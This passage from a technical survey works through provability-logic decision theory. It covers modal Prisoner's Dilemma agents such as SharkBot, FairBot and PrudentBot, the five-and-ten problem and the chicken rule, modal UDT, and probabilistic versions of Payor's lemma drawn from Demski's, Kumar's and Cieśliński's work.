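Joseph's own proposal, SharkBot, came earlier in the same thread. It uses ◇x, short for ¬□¬x, which says that x is possible in the sense that PA does not refute it. In a Kripke model, ◇x holds at a world if x holds at some world its arrows reach. The forum's stored copies have lost Joseph's formula, but his description of it gives

P ↔ □(□P→Q) ∧ ◇(□¬P→¬Q).

The first condition is the same as the Payor-style FairBot's. The second weakens the condition that caused the problem, since it only has to be *possible* that the opponent defects if SharkBot provably defects. As Payor restates it, SharkBot defects if it can prove that the opponent cooperates while SharkBot provably defects.

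SharkBot does exploit CooperateBot. When Q is true, SharkBot's rule becomes P ↔ ◇◇P, so ¬P is equivalent to □□¬P, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢¬P. Joseph was also fairly sure that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But if □ means provability in PA, SharkBot does not cooperate with itself and does badly against FairBot.

FairBot's move is □P, so the first condition holds trivially. The other becomes ◇(□¬P→¬□P). The part in parentheses means that P is not both provable and refutable, which is equivalent to PA being consistent, so the condition is that PA does not refute its own consistency. This is true, so SharkBot cooperates. But it is unprovable in PA, so FairBot finds no proof of P and defects, leaving SharkBot with a score of 0.

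More generally, FairBot defects against any agent whose cooperation requires that some proof *not* exist. A proof that such an agent cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent. PrudentBot avoids this problem because both of its searches look for proofs that exist when it meets a suitable partner. The scores are as follows, with 3 for exploiting the opponent and 0 for being exploited:

| Agent | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against its copy |
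|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, or Payor-style agent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot (2014) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payor-style PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SharkBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These scores assume unlimited, error-free proof search. Another commenter, after discussing it with Joseph, preferred SharkBot for players who have limited time and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a player proves that its provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate, but runs out of time on the remaining condition. The Payor-style PrudentBot then defects because it hasn't proved that the opponent would punish defection, while SharkBot cooperates because it hasn't proved that it could defect without being punished.

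The commenter worries that weak reasoners will often fail to see that a stronger opponent would punish them. Under the Payor-style PrudentBot's rule, they defect in exactly these cases, and both sides lose. The commenter uses "rock" to mean an opponent that cooperates even when the other player is certain to defect, and thinks a player should make sure it faces a rock before exploiting it.

Payor found this convincing. He concluded that an agent should exploit its opponent only when it has constructive knowledge that it can, and should not defect by default. His own version of the condition is ¬□(□¬P→Q), meaning there is no proof that the opponent cooperates if the agent provably defects. Read literally in PA, this condition has SharkBot's weakness, and FairBot exploits it in the same way. Payor expected the literal reading to cause trouble and took this as a reason to look for a better translation,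 probably by first getting a program with a bounded search right. If the search is bounded, an opponent can check that it finds no proof, because there are only finitely many candidates.

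## Choosing among several actions

FairBot and its relatives follow rules written for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which already specify the outcome to aim for. The agent only checks whether it can get that outcome. A general decision procedure has to start from a set of actions and a ranking of payoffs. A proof-based agent could look for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get that payoff" and take the action with the best proven payoff, but this obvious design can fail even when the right choice is trivial.

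### The five-and-ten problem

An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its payoff U is the value of the bill it takes. Let F be the statement that it takes the $5 bill and T the statement that it takes the $10 bill, so exactly one of F and T is true. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a kind of agent that Slepnev described in 2011 as a model of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy with the best expected result given that its own algorithm follows that policy.

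The agent knows its own source code and the rules of the game. For each bill, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves it would get by taking that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. The agent uses an oracle to check whether PA proves a given sentence, so no search runs forever.

Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. Then:

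1. ⊢ F → U=5, by the rules of the game.
2. ⊢ "The agent records 5 for the $5 bill", because it tries 5 first and line 1 is provable.
3. ⊢ □F → □¬T, because taking one bill excludes taking the other.
4. ⊢ □F → □(T→U=0), because ¬T makes any implication that starts with T true.
5. ⊢ □F → "the agent records 0 for the $10 bill", because it tries 0 first.
6. ⊢ □F → F, from lines 2 and 5, since 5 is more than 0.
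7. ⊢ F, by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the $5, and it has made no logical error. The sentence "if I take the $10, I get 0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. Such implications are called spurious counterfactuals because the agent treats them as information about what an action would lead to.

Lines 2 and 5 depend on the search order. PA also proves T→U=10, and if the agent tried 10 first for the $10 bill, it would record 10 and the argument would fail at line 5. Benson-Tilsen works out the agent's choice for every search order. With these two bills, ignoring ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. The danger arises when PA can prove enough about the agent's search to infer "the agent will act on that proof" from "there is a proof".

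The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a starker example. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. If x is the statement that the agent kills itself, the rule gives □x→x, so by Löb's theorem the agent kills itself. Nobody would write this rule on purpose, since a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. In the five-and-ten problem, the same rule appears at line 6 as a side effect of comparing payoffs.

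### Playing chicken

The usual fix is a clause that Vladimir Nesov added to Slepnev's agent. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose PA proved ¬T. The agent would find the proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove ¬T, and by the same reasoning it doesn't prove ¬F. It also doesn't prove the spurious counterfactual T→U=0, because it proves T→U=10, and the two together would imply ¬T. The agent therefore records the true payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the $10.

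The clause can also be built into the search order. Suppose the agent first tries a payoff higher than any it could get, such as 100. PA can prove T→U=100 only by proving ¬T, and the agent would respond to that proof by taking the action it had proved it wouldn't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that, when payoffs have no upper limit, this is the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff. If the agent starts some search at an ordinary payoff, one can design a game in which it proves that it won't take the best action and then takes a worse one.

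This fix has its own problems. The agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the clause if it could edit its own code. It also seems odd to have a rule that serves only as a threat. A sound system never proves that the agent won't take an available action, so the agent never carries out the threat.

### Payor's mechanism on the same problem

Now let the agent take the $10 if a mechanism X fires, and the $5 otherwise. X has the form X ↔ □(□X→G), with "I get 10" as its target G. The agent gets 10 exactly when X fires, so PA proves G equivalent to X, and the definition becomes

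X ↔ □(□X→X).

One direction of this equivalence is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma, so ⊢X. The mechanism fires and the agent takes the $10. With the other encoding, X ↔ □(X→G), the condition becomes □(X→X). The boxed sentence is a tautology, so X is even easier to prove.

The spurious counterfactual can't mislead this agent, because the agent only checks whether firing would reach the target and doesn't compare the $10 with anything. It also doesn't need a separate chicken clause, because X ↔ □(X→G) already gives the chicken rule for X, ⊢□¬X→X. A proof of ¬X would make X fire, so a consistent PA never proves ¬X.

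The encoding with □X has the same property, though the proof is longer. Suppose □¬X. Internal necessitation gives both ¬X and □¬X inside the box. If □X also held there, □⊥ would follow. But □⊥ implies every boxed sentence, including X, which contradicts ¬X. So □X is false inside the box, which makes □X→G true there, and therefore X holds.

The mechanism solves an easier problem than the original agent faced, because it was given the target of 10. A mechanism that takes the $5 and has the target "I get 5" would also fire. To choose between actions, an agent needs several mechanisms and a way to rank them.

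### Trying targets in order

In a 2026 comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor suggests that an agent with several possible reasons to act could have a self-referential mechanism for each and try them in sequence. He had not worked out what this would look like. The natural order is from the best target to the worst, so that the agent settles for a target of 5 only if it can't reach 10. Such a list will often contain targets that no action can reach.

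Put one of these first. Let Y be a mechanism that takes the $5 in order to get 100. If Y does not fire, the agent consults X, which takes the $10 in order to get 10. If neither fires, the agent takes nothing. PA refutes U=100, so Y's definition, Y ↔ □(□Y→U=100), reduces to

Y ↔ □¬□Y.

The Payor-style agent's rule against DefectBot reduces to the same equation, whose solution is Y ↔ □⊥. So if PA is consistent, Y is false, but PA cannot prove that it is.

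This causes trouble for X. The agent now gets 10 only if X fires and Y does not, so X's target is X∧¬Y, which is equivalent to X∧¬□⊥. Then:

1. ⊢ X ↔ □(□X → X∧¬□⊥), by the definition of X.
2. ⊢ □⊥ → □X, because an inconsistent system proves everything.
3. ⊢ (□X → X∧¬□⊥) → ¬□⊥. If □⊥ were true, line 2 would give □X, and the implication would then give ¬□⊥.
4. ⊢ X → □¬□⊥, by monotonicity from line 3, with line 1.

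So X fires only if PA proves its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. Neither mechanism fires, and the agent gets nothing. The encoding □(X→G) doesn't help, because X is still a boxed sentence and □⊥ still implies it. PA's inability to prove that a mechanism won't fire protected X from the five-and-ten argument, but it also makes the list fail, because no later mechanism can rely on an earlier one not firing.

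We can fix this by defining X using provability in PA+1, written □₁, so that X ↔ □₁(□₁X → X∧¬□⊥). Since ¬□⊥ is an axiom of PA+1, it drops out, leaving X ↔ □₁(□₁X→X). Necessitation and monotonicity also hold for □₁, so Payor's lemma gives ⊢X. The agent finds that Y does not trigger an action, so it checks X and takes the $10.

There is a reason to use PA+1 here. PA proves that the additional axiom, ¬□⊥, is equivalent to ¬Y, which means that the earlier mechanism did not fire. The agent consults X only when ¬Y is true. If ¬Y were false, Y would already have determined the agent's action, so X's mistake would have no effect.

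Longer lists need a stronger theory for each successive mechanism. A mechanism that uses PA+1 to pursue an impossible target fires exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent, so the next mechanism needs PA+2 to rule that out. If the first mechanism uses PA, the second PA+1, the third PA+2 and so on, each theory can prove that no earlier mechanism with an impossible target fires. The agent then gets the best payoff on its list, provided PA can prove each action's payoff.

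The repair fails when another player has to predict the agent, because it strengthens the agent's reasoning but not the other player's. Payor wanted to build a PrudentBot that tries "I defect and you cooperate" first, then "we both cooperate", and defects if neither works. Against FairBot, this agent cooperates only if its defecting mechanism doesn't trigger. As with SharkBot, FairBot can't prove this, so it defects. Mutual cooperation is then impossible, so the agent defects by default and each player scores 1. Payor also noted that other agents find it hard to establish that this one "won't find some clever reason to activate the defect branch".

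### How modal UDT compares

Modal UDT is a version of Slepnev's agent written in provability logic. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst and, for each payoff, through the actions in a fixed order. When it finds a proof that taking an action yields that payoff, it takes the action. If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action.

For the two bills, modal UDT needs only PA, even with 100 at the top of its list. A proof of F→U=100 or T→U=100 would prove that the agent doesn't take the corresponding bill, and the best-first search plays chicken with such proofs by taking that bill. When the search reaches 10, T→U=10 follows directly from the rules of the game. The agent doesn't have to prove that its earlier searches failed, because T means that it takes the $10. "X fires" is a weaker hypothesis, since an earlier mechanism may have overruled X. Payor's mechanism has narrower self-reference.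 It checks the effect of one condition rather than the whole agent's action, so it must also account for everything else that could determine the action.

Modal UDT needs stronger systems when the payoffs depend on what is provable. Suppose the $10 bill is worth 10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, and the agent checks the $10 before the $5 at each payoff. If PA were inconsistent, the first search would succeed and the agent would take the $10. A proof that taking the $10 yields 10 would therefore also prove PA consistent, so the agent finds no such proof and takes the $5. It takes the $10 if it searches in PA+1 instead.

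The known optimality results concern problems where the payoff provably depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it reached the decision. For each such problem, adding a certain true sentence to PA lets modal UDT get the best payoff any agent could get. The forum post *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival procedure that provability logic can describe, provided modal UDT's system proves which action the rival takes and what payoff it gets. Since the payoff depends only on the action, the system also proves that modal UDT would get the same payoff by taking the same action. The best-first search reaches that option unless it has already found one at least as good.

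A comment under the post simplifies the condition further. Searching in PA+n is enough if n is large enough for the problem, because sufficiently strong consistency assumptions settle all the relevant questions. This also holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule. No single n works for every problem, because the $10 bill could instead be worth something only if PA+n is consistent. Like the list of mechanisms, modal UDT has to move to stronger systems, but it starts doing so later.

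These results do not cover games against players who respond to proofs about the agent. For such games, *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of a modal agent to any number of actions. Each action gets a formula, and GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas holds. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents in one role, some modal agent in the other role beats them all.

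The proof uses a Kripke model that is a chain of worlds, each with arrows to all those below it. A modal agent's move changes only finitely many times going up the chain. An opponent can play, at each world, the move that would have won at the world just below, so it wins at every world after the agent's move stops changing. If the opponent stops adjusting its move at a high enough world, it is a modal agent too. Choosing at random among modal agents doesn't help, because for any probability below 1, some opponent wins with at least that probability.

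### Demski's two procedures

Payor's lists still need someone to write down the mechanisms. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), Demski looked for a more systematic way to turn each theorem into a decision procedure. Critch's rule for groups does not help as it stands, because it is a fixed strategy for a known game and needs cooperation to be defined beforehand.

Demski sets out the analogy in a table, where x is an outcome and a is an action. Stored copies of the post have lost the table's formulas, but the row labels and the surrounding text suggest the following:

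| | Löb | Payor |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the theorem | □(□x→x) → □x | □(□(□x→x)→x) → □x |
| Condition for belief | □(□x→x) | □(□(□x→x)→x) |
| What to make provably true, for good x | □x→x | □(□x→x)→x |
| Condition of the line above | □x | □(□x→x) |
| That condition, given an action | □(a→x) | □(a→(□x→x)) |
| Proofs to search for, seeking the best x | a→x | a→(□x→x) |

In the Löb column, the agent looks for the best outcome that provably follows from one of its actions, and takes that action. This fits Löb's theorem because acting this way makes belief in a good outcome come true. With a best-first search, the procedure is modal UDT. In the Payor column, the agent instead looks for an action that provably makes belief in a good outcome reliable.

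Demski sees a close relation between the two procedures in PA because PA proves □x→x exactly when it proves x. The relation is less secure when both statements are conditional on an action a. Suppose PA proves a→(□x→x) and also a→□a, which means that the agent's action is legible, in the sense that PA can prove the agent takes it whenever it does. If PA proves a→x and the agent does a, then □a and □(a→x) give □x, and hence x. So ⊢□(a→x)→(a→x), and Löb's theorem gives ⊢a→x. The two searches then agree. But an agent that looks for the *best* outcome acts partly because it found no proof of a better one, which makes its action illegible, so this argument does not apply to it.

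This matters in the example of the two bills. If both procedures try 100, then 10, then 5, checking the $10 before the $5 each time, modal UDT takes the $10 and the Payor agent takes the $5. Let x be "I get 100". PA refutes x, so □x→x amounts to the consistency of PA. If PA were inconsistent, the Payor agent's first search would succeed and it would take the $10. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes the $5, PA is consistent. This is equivalent to F→(□x→x), the sentence the agent is looking for. To prove the corresponding sentence for the $10, PA would have to prove its own consistency, so the agent doesn't find a proof. The agent takes the $5 because this makes a proof of x "reliable", but only in the sense that PA never proves x.

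On this reading, the Payor column is not yet a usable procedure, even for agents with perfect proof search. Demski presents it as an attempt to force the analogy and is unsure it is the right one. He doesn't think it generalises Critch's strategy, and he sees no way to generalise that strategy without giving the agent data about the other agents, which he finds unnatural. He wanted a Payor-based procedure mainly to handle uncertainty, but he says he does not know how to derive one for the probabilistic case.

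### When acting on belief is fatalism

In both columns, some kind of belief brings about an outcome, so the fatalism objection posted under *Comparing Payor & Löb* applies to both. The objection is that the disposition □x→x, which Critch calls trustworthiness in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, is harmful when x is bad.

The commenter illustrates this with a prediction market. If people respond to a high probability of x by working to bring x about, they raise the probability further. This is useful when x is a good project, but it makes a forecast of catastrophe self-fulfilling.

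The agent could instead have the opposite disposition towards bad outcomes, □x→¬x. The commenter points out that x can still happen even though this stops the agent from believing it will. For example, an agent that does x exactly when it cannot prove that it will, x ↔ ¬□x, has this disposition. This makes x the sentence Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem. PA does not prove x, so x is true and the agent does it. The chicken rule has the same form, with "I do not take this action" for x, and the same limitation. It keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take the $10, but the agent takes the $10 only because it then compares the true payoffs.

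For groups, the commenter reads □(□x→x) as coordination around a shared hope. A new coalition has to work out what it hopes for as it forms, because no single member chooses the hope and nobody could have programmed it into the members beforehand. The members then have to decide whether to endorse it, which Payor's lemma does not settle.

The theorems still hold under this objection, but whether the agent acts well depends on how its targets are chosen. In Payor's list, the ranking determines them. The five-and-ten agent also ranks its payoffs correctly, yet it ends up with a fatalistic disposition because it uses a proof about its own action to work out what its actions lead to. So besides endorsing the right outcomes, the agent needs to work out consequences in a way that its predictions about itself don't distort.

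### Separating the report from the action

In the 2026 comments on the Kripke-frames post, transhumanist_atom_understander proposes building the agent from two modules. A "quant" reports the consequences of actions, and a "manager" acts on the report. A complete report covers every available action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such report might be that the opponent will cooperate if the agent cooperates and defect if the agent defects. A prudent manager cooperates when it receives that report and defects otherwise.

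The quant searches through proofs in an order set by a random seed that nobody knows in advance, and it hands over the first complete report it finds. The five-and-ten argument needed PA to prove that the agent would find "if I take the $10, I get 0" before the true report. PA doesn't prove this when the seed is unknown and can produce any search order, even if reports still use ordinary implications. If PA did prove that the agent takes the $5 whatever the seed, some seed would still put the true report first and the manager would take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The spurious report therefore has no proof that covers all seeds, and the agent takes the $10 without an explicit chicken rule.

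The consistency problem remains, because if PA were inconsistent, the quant could find any report and the manager could take any action. Running the agent with a known seed shows what it does, but proving what it does for *every* seed requires assuming that the quant can find only one report. FairBot would therefore defect against such an agent too.

The proposal also doesn't settle what a report should consist of. Its author doubts that "if I act, then this happens" should be a plain implication, and leaves the choice open by borrowing notation from the literature on functional decision theory, a relative of UDT. One candidate is □A→B. In the same discussion, Payor agrees with the general approach and says he is looking for a better notion than "some finite proof exists". The proposal's author no longer plans to write down modal agents directly, and would rather start with an algorithm and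 find the logic that describes it.

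## Replacing proof with probability

Outside mathematics, agents rarely have proofs about each other. An agent that has read its opponent's code may still be only 95% sure what the code will do. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski's main complaint about Löb-based cooperation is that it degrades badly when agents have this kind of confidence instead of certainty. Payor's lemma looks more promising because it requires less of □.

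To adapt the lemma, let Pr(x) be the probability that an agent assigns to x, and fix a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. In this section, □x means Pr(x) > p, or "the agent believes x". The formal system has a symbol for Pr, so its sentences can refer to probabilities, including their own. The symbol ⊢ now means provability in this system.

### Where Löb's theorem fails

Belief above a threshold does not obey distributivity. Let the threshold p be 0.9, and take 100 equally likely cases. Suppose a is false in 9 of them, and a is true but b is false in another 9. Then a and a→b each have probability 0.91, so the agent believes both. If b is also false in the first 9 cases, its probability is only 0.82, so the agent does not believe it. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* calculates that, in general, if a and a→b each have probability above p, b is guaranteed only a probability above 2p−1, which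 is 0.8 here.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses distributivity to get from □(□Ψ→P) to □□Ψ→□P. With probabilities, this step gives □P only at a lower threshold. The theorem's hypothesis, □P→P, requires □P at the original threshold, so the proof cannot use it.

Internal necessitation fails too, at least for thresholds of one half or more. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to ¬□λ, "the agent does not believe this sentence", and suppose that □x→□□x were an axiom. Then:

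1. ⊢ □λ → □□λ, by the supposed axiom.
2. ⊢ □□λ → □¬λ, by monotonicity, because □λ is equivalent to ¬λ.
3. ⊢ ¬□λ, because the probabilities of λ and ¬λ add up to 1 and cannot both exceed p.
4. ⊢ λ, by the definition of λ.
5. ⊢ □λ, by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2023), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, make this argument about beliefs with probability exactly 1. *Type-free* means that probabilities apply to sentences about probability. Some form of the principle may be salvageable, since *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues that introspection is consistent if it is stated with a truth predicate.

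Löb's theorem is also false for beliefs. A system with the ordinary rules of probability proves that a contradiction has probability 0. It therefore proves ¬□⊥, and so □⊥→⊥. If Löb's theorem held, the system would prove ⊥. A coin toss is a less extreme example. If I know that I give heads a probability of one half, I am certain that I don't believe heads. I am therefore certain of "if I believe heads, the coin will land heads", but this gives me no reason to expect heads.

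Two FairBots that act on beliefs may not cooperate. Their rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, so if each is certain that both will defect, they do, and their certainty is correct.

### The lemma for beliefs

In March 2023, Demski proved Payor's lemma for beliefs from two axioms about probability, which have the form of rules:

- Axiom 1: if ⊢a, then ⊢Pr(a) = 1.
- Axiom 2: if ⊢a→b, then ⊢Pr(a) ≤ Pr(b).

Axiom 1 gives necessitation, since 1 is greater than p. Axiom 2 gives monotonicity, since Pr(b) exceeds p whenever Pr(a) does. The six-line proof of Payor's lemma uses no other rules for □, so each line also holds for beliefs, and ⊢□(□x→x)→x still yields ⊢x.

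Line 2 of that proof, ⊢□x→□(□x→x), doesn't need distributivity, because the implication from x to □x→x is a theorem and not just a belief. Axiom 2 therefore makes □x→x at least as probable as x.

The proof that two Payor-style agents with different code cooperate also needs only necessitation and monotonicity, so it still holds when the agents act on beliefs. With beliefs, the choice between Payor's rule and FairBot's changes what the agents do, whereas in PA it changed only how cooperation was proved.

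However, this result allows only limited uncertainty. The hypothesis must be a theorem, so the agents must be able to prove how the others' beliefs lead to their actions. The sentence they check, □x→x, then has probability 1, and any threshold below 1 would work. An agent that is only 95% sure of the others' rules cannot apply the lemma directly.

### Whether the axioms are consistent

Demski presented his proof with the warning "too good to be true?" because he didn't know whether the axioms behind it were sound. The first two are consistent, but only in an unhelpful sense, because one can satisfy them by giving every sentence probability 1, including contradictions. He therefore proposed adding two more:

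- Axiom 0: if ⊢¬a, then ⊢Pr(a) = 0.
- Axiom 3: ⊢Pr(a) + Pr(b) = Pr(a∧b) + Pr(a∨b).

The four axioms apply even to sentences that mention Pr, so they are less innocuous than they look. Demski worried about sentences such as "this sentence has probability below one half", a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, and left open whether the axioms are consistent when such sentences are present.

They are consistent, and the answer had appeared in print three weeks before he asked. The finitely additive system of Cieśliński and colleagues contains Axioms 1 and 3 and the rule that Pr(¬x) = 1 − Pr(x). Axiom 0 follows from this rule and Axiom 1. Axiom 2 follows from their result that if a→b has probability 1, then b is at least as probable as a. They show that the system has a model in which the numbers are the ordinary ones, so it is consistent.

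Their method repeatedly revises an assignment of probabilities. At each stage, a sentence gets probability 1 if it is true when "Pr" refers to the previous stage's assignment, and 0 otherwise. After the first revision, the assignment obeys the rules of probability. If a sentence is true at every stage from some point on, the sentence that gives it probability 1 is true from the next stage on, so each use of Axiom 1 requires only one more stage. A proof uses the axiom finitely often, so every theorem is eventually true and stays true. A contradiction is never true, so the system doesn't prove one. The liar sentence switches between true and false forever, but this isn't a problem because the system proves neither it nor its negation.

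This construction gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, which is odd for a theory of uncertainty. One can adapt it by adding a coin and averaging over heads and tails at each revision. Heads then has probability one half at every stage, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Cieśliński and colleagues rule out adding either of two principles of self-knowledge to the system: that if an agent is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain, and that if it is less than certain of something, it is certain that it is less than certain. Payor's lemma doesn't need either principle.

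### Kumar's construction and the objection to it

In November 2023, Kumar tried to answer Demski's question with a different theory, a logic of self-referential probability by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their logic gives sentences probabilities instead of truth values and lets a language describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost exactly. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this result a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth.

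The central condition is a reflection principle. If the probability of x lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, then the sentence "a < Pr(x) < b" has probability 1. The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision, though not exactly. Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but the theorem doesn't give a way to compute them. Kumar accepts that his agents' beliefs are uncomputable and treats them as idealisations.

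*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities can't be exact. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is below 1". If L had a probability below 1, the agent would be certain of that by reflection and therefore certain of L, which is a contradiction. So L must have probability 1. With exact self-knowledge, the agent would know this and reject L. With the weaker principle, it is certain only that the probability of L is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, and it can still think that the probability is infinitesimally below 1. In *Logical Induction* (2016), where probabilities behave like market prices, trading similarly pushes the price of such a sentence towards the threshold it mentions.

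To use Payor's lemma in this logic, Kumar has to derive necessitation and monotonicity. He derives both by assuming that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the background theory proves it. For necessitation, if ⊢x, then x has probability 1, so □x has probability 1 by reflection, and therefore ⊢□x by the assumption. He derives monotonicity by moving between proof and probability in the same way.

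Demski replied in the comments that the assumption is false and gave L as a counterexample. L has probability 1 but isn't provable. It is also false, because it is the claim that its own probability is below 1. Kumar's argument therefore doesn't establish the two rules. On 24 October 2024, Kumar added a note saying that the post's framing was "somewhat confused and should not be taken literally", though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

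One possible repair is to read ⊢x as "x has probability 1", which makes Kumar's assumption true by definition. Necessitation then follows from reflection. Monotonicity does too, except when both sentences have probability exactly p. In that case, reflection allows the agent to doubt whether either sentence is above the threshold, so it might think that x could be above it and y not, even if x implies y. To rule this out, the agent must be certain that its probabilities obey Axiom 2. Demski had already identified this gap in March 2023, when he wrote that he needed self-knowledge about the rules of probability, while Christiano and his co-authors had studied self-knowledge about probability values.

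The LessWrong topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as something that may or may not work out. But the lemma doesn't depend on Kumar's argument. The system of Cieśliński and his co-authors has both rules from the start, so the lemma holds there without the reflection principle.

### Three agents with different thresholds

Kumar's theorem about groups is also valid once the two rules are in place. Let A, B and C cooperate when their confidence exceeds thresholds a, b and c, and write □_a x for Pr(x) > a. Let e be the highest of the three thresholds, and let E again mean that everyone cooperates. The agents' conditions are

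⊢ □_a(□_e E→E) → A

⊢ □_b(□_e E→E) → B

⊢ □_c(□_e E→E) → C

If the thresholds are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, then e is 0.95. A belief above 0.95 is also above the other two thresholds, so the conditions combine to give ⊢□_e(□_e E→E)→E. The lemma then gives ⊢E.

This proof has a gap if the agents have separate beliefs, as Kumar says they do. The most cautious agent may be 96% confident of something that another agent thinks unlikely, so one agent's probability can exceed the highest threshold while another's is below its own threshold. Critch's definition for agents with different formal systems suggests replacing □_e with □_E, where □_E x means that each agent's probability for x exceeds that agent's own threshold. If each agent's probabilities obey Axioms 1 and 2, then □_E obeys necessitation and monotonicity, and the proof works without a highest threshold.

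### Agents that sometimes fail

A commenter under Kumar's post asked what happens if the agents are unreliable, so that an agent whose condition is met is only likely to cooperate. Suppose each of the three agents cooperates with probability at least 0.9 when its condition is met. Each then fails with probability at most 0.1, so at least one fails with probability at most 0.3, and all three cooperate with probability at least 0.7. This probability can be as low as 0.7 if no two agents ever fail together. If the failures are independent, the bound rises to 0.9³, or about 0.73.

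To apply the lemma, choose a number w below 0.7 and let F be the sentence Pr(E) > w. The agents now check □_e F→F instead of □_e E→E:

1. ⊢ □_e(□_e F→F) → Pr(A), Pr(B) and Pr(C) are all at least 0.9, by the agents' conditions.
2. ⊢ □_e(□_e F→F) → Pr(E) ≥ 0.7, from line 1.
3. ⊢ □_e(□_e F→F) → F, because w is below 0.7.
4. ⊢ F, by the lemma with F for x.

The thresholds a, b, c and e can still be anything below 1, provided that e is the highest of them. But if the three agents are each 90% reliable, w must be below 0.7. For w to exceed 0.9, each agent would need to be about 96.7% reliable. As the commenter noted, three agents that are each more than two-thirds reliable support some positive w, though it may be tiny. Larger groups need higher reliability, and ten agents that are each 90% reliable have no guarantee of joint cooperation.

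The probabilistic version also supports a weaker kind of conclusion. In his reply to the commenter, Demski contrasts proving E with proving that E has some probability. If the system proves E and we trust its proofs, we can conclude that the agents cooperate. If it proves only that E has some probability, we can conclude only that the agents assign that probability to cooperation, and we need a further reason to think their beliefs are accurate. The conditions in this version can therefore hold even if all three agents fail to cooperate.

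Cieśliński and colleagues prove that no consistent version of their system can close this gap with an axiom, applied to every sentence, that the agents' probabilities are accurate. An example is the axiom that x has probability r on the assumption that Pr(x) = r, which fails for L. Evidence that the agents are well calibrated therefore has to come from outside the system, such as from their record in earlier games.

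### Cooperating with a known defector

The group strategy has a more serious defect. Suppose that one member always defects and everyone knows this, so the system refutes E. Using a single threshold for simplicity, any member A that follows the strategy reasons as follows:

1. ⊢ ¬E, because one member defects.
2. ⊢ Pr(E) = 0, by Axiom 0.
3. ⊢ ¬□E, because 0 is below the threshold.
4. ⊢ □E → E, because its first half is false.
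5. ⊢ □(□E→E), by necessitation.
6. ⊢ A, by A's condition.

A cooperates with a player that it knows will defect. When □ means provability in PA, A is safe from this because line 3 would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. The corresponding fact for beliefs is that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. Axiom 0, which makes Pr behave like a probability, also makes this fact provable, so the agent loses its protection.

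Demski's proof of the lemma doesn't use Axiom 0. Without Axiom 0, the argument stops at line 2. Axioms 1 and 2 allow every sentence to have probability 1, in which case □E is true. But dropping Axiom 0 is not a serious remedy, because an agent that might believe contradictions has no use for probabilities.

With a threshold of 0.9, A also cooperates with an opponent that decides by tossing a fair coin, because E has a probability of at most one half and line 3 still holds. With the payoffs used throughout, A scores 1 on average but would score 2 by defecting. Kumar describes his group strategy as a version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors", but an agent following it cooperates whenever it can prove that group cooperation is too unlikely to believe. The version for unreliable agents has the same flaw, since Pr(E) = 0 also refutes F.

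The two-player rule, A ↔ □(□A→B), does somewhat better. Against DefectBot it becomes A ↔ □¬□A, and under Demski's four axioms the system can neither prove nor refute A. If it proved A, it would also prove □A, so ¬□A would have probability 0 and A would be false. If it refuted A, it would prove ¬□A and then □¬□A, which is equivalent to A. In the construction that revises probabilities in stages, the agent alternately cooperates for two stages and defects for two, as it did when "provably" meant "yesterday".

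Under the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, the answer is more definite but stranger. If the agent gave A a probability above p, it would be certain of □A, and A would have probability 0. If it gave A a probability below p, it would be certain of ¬□A, and A would have probability 1. The agent must therefore give A a probability of exactly p. With a threshold of 0.9, it is 90% confident that it will cooperate with DefectBot.

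### What a safer rule needs

The obvious correction to the group strategy, requiring □E as well as □(□E→E), reduces the condition to □E, because line 2 of the lemma's proof shows that □E already implies □(□E→E). This is FairBot's rule for a group, which needs Löb's theorem to guarantee cooperation.

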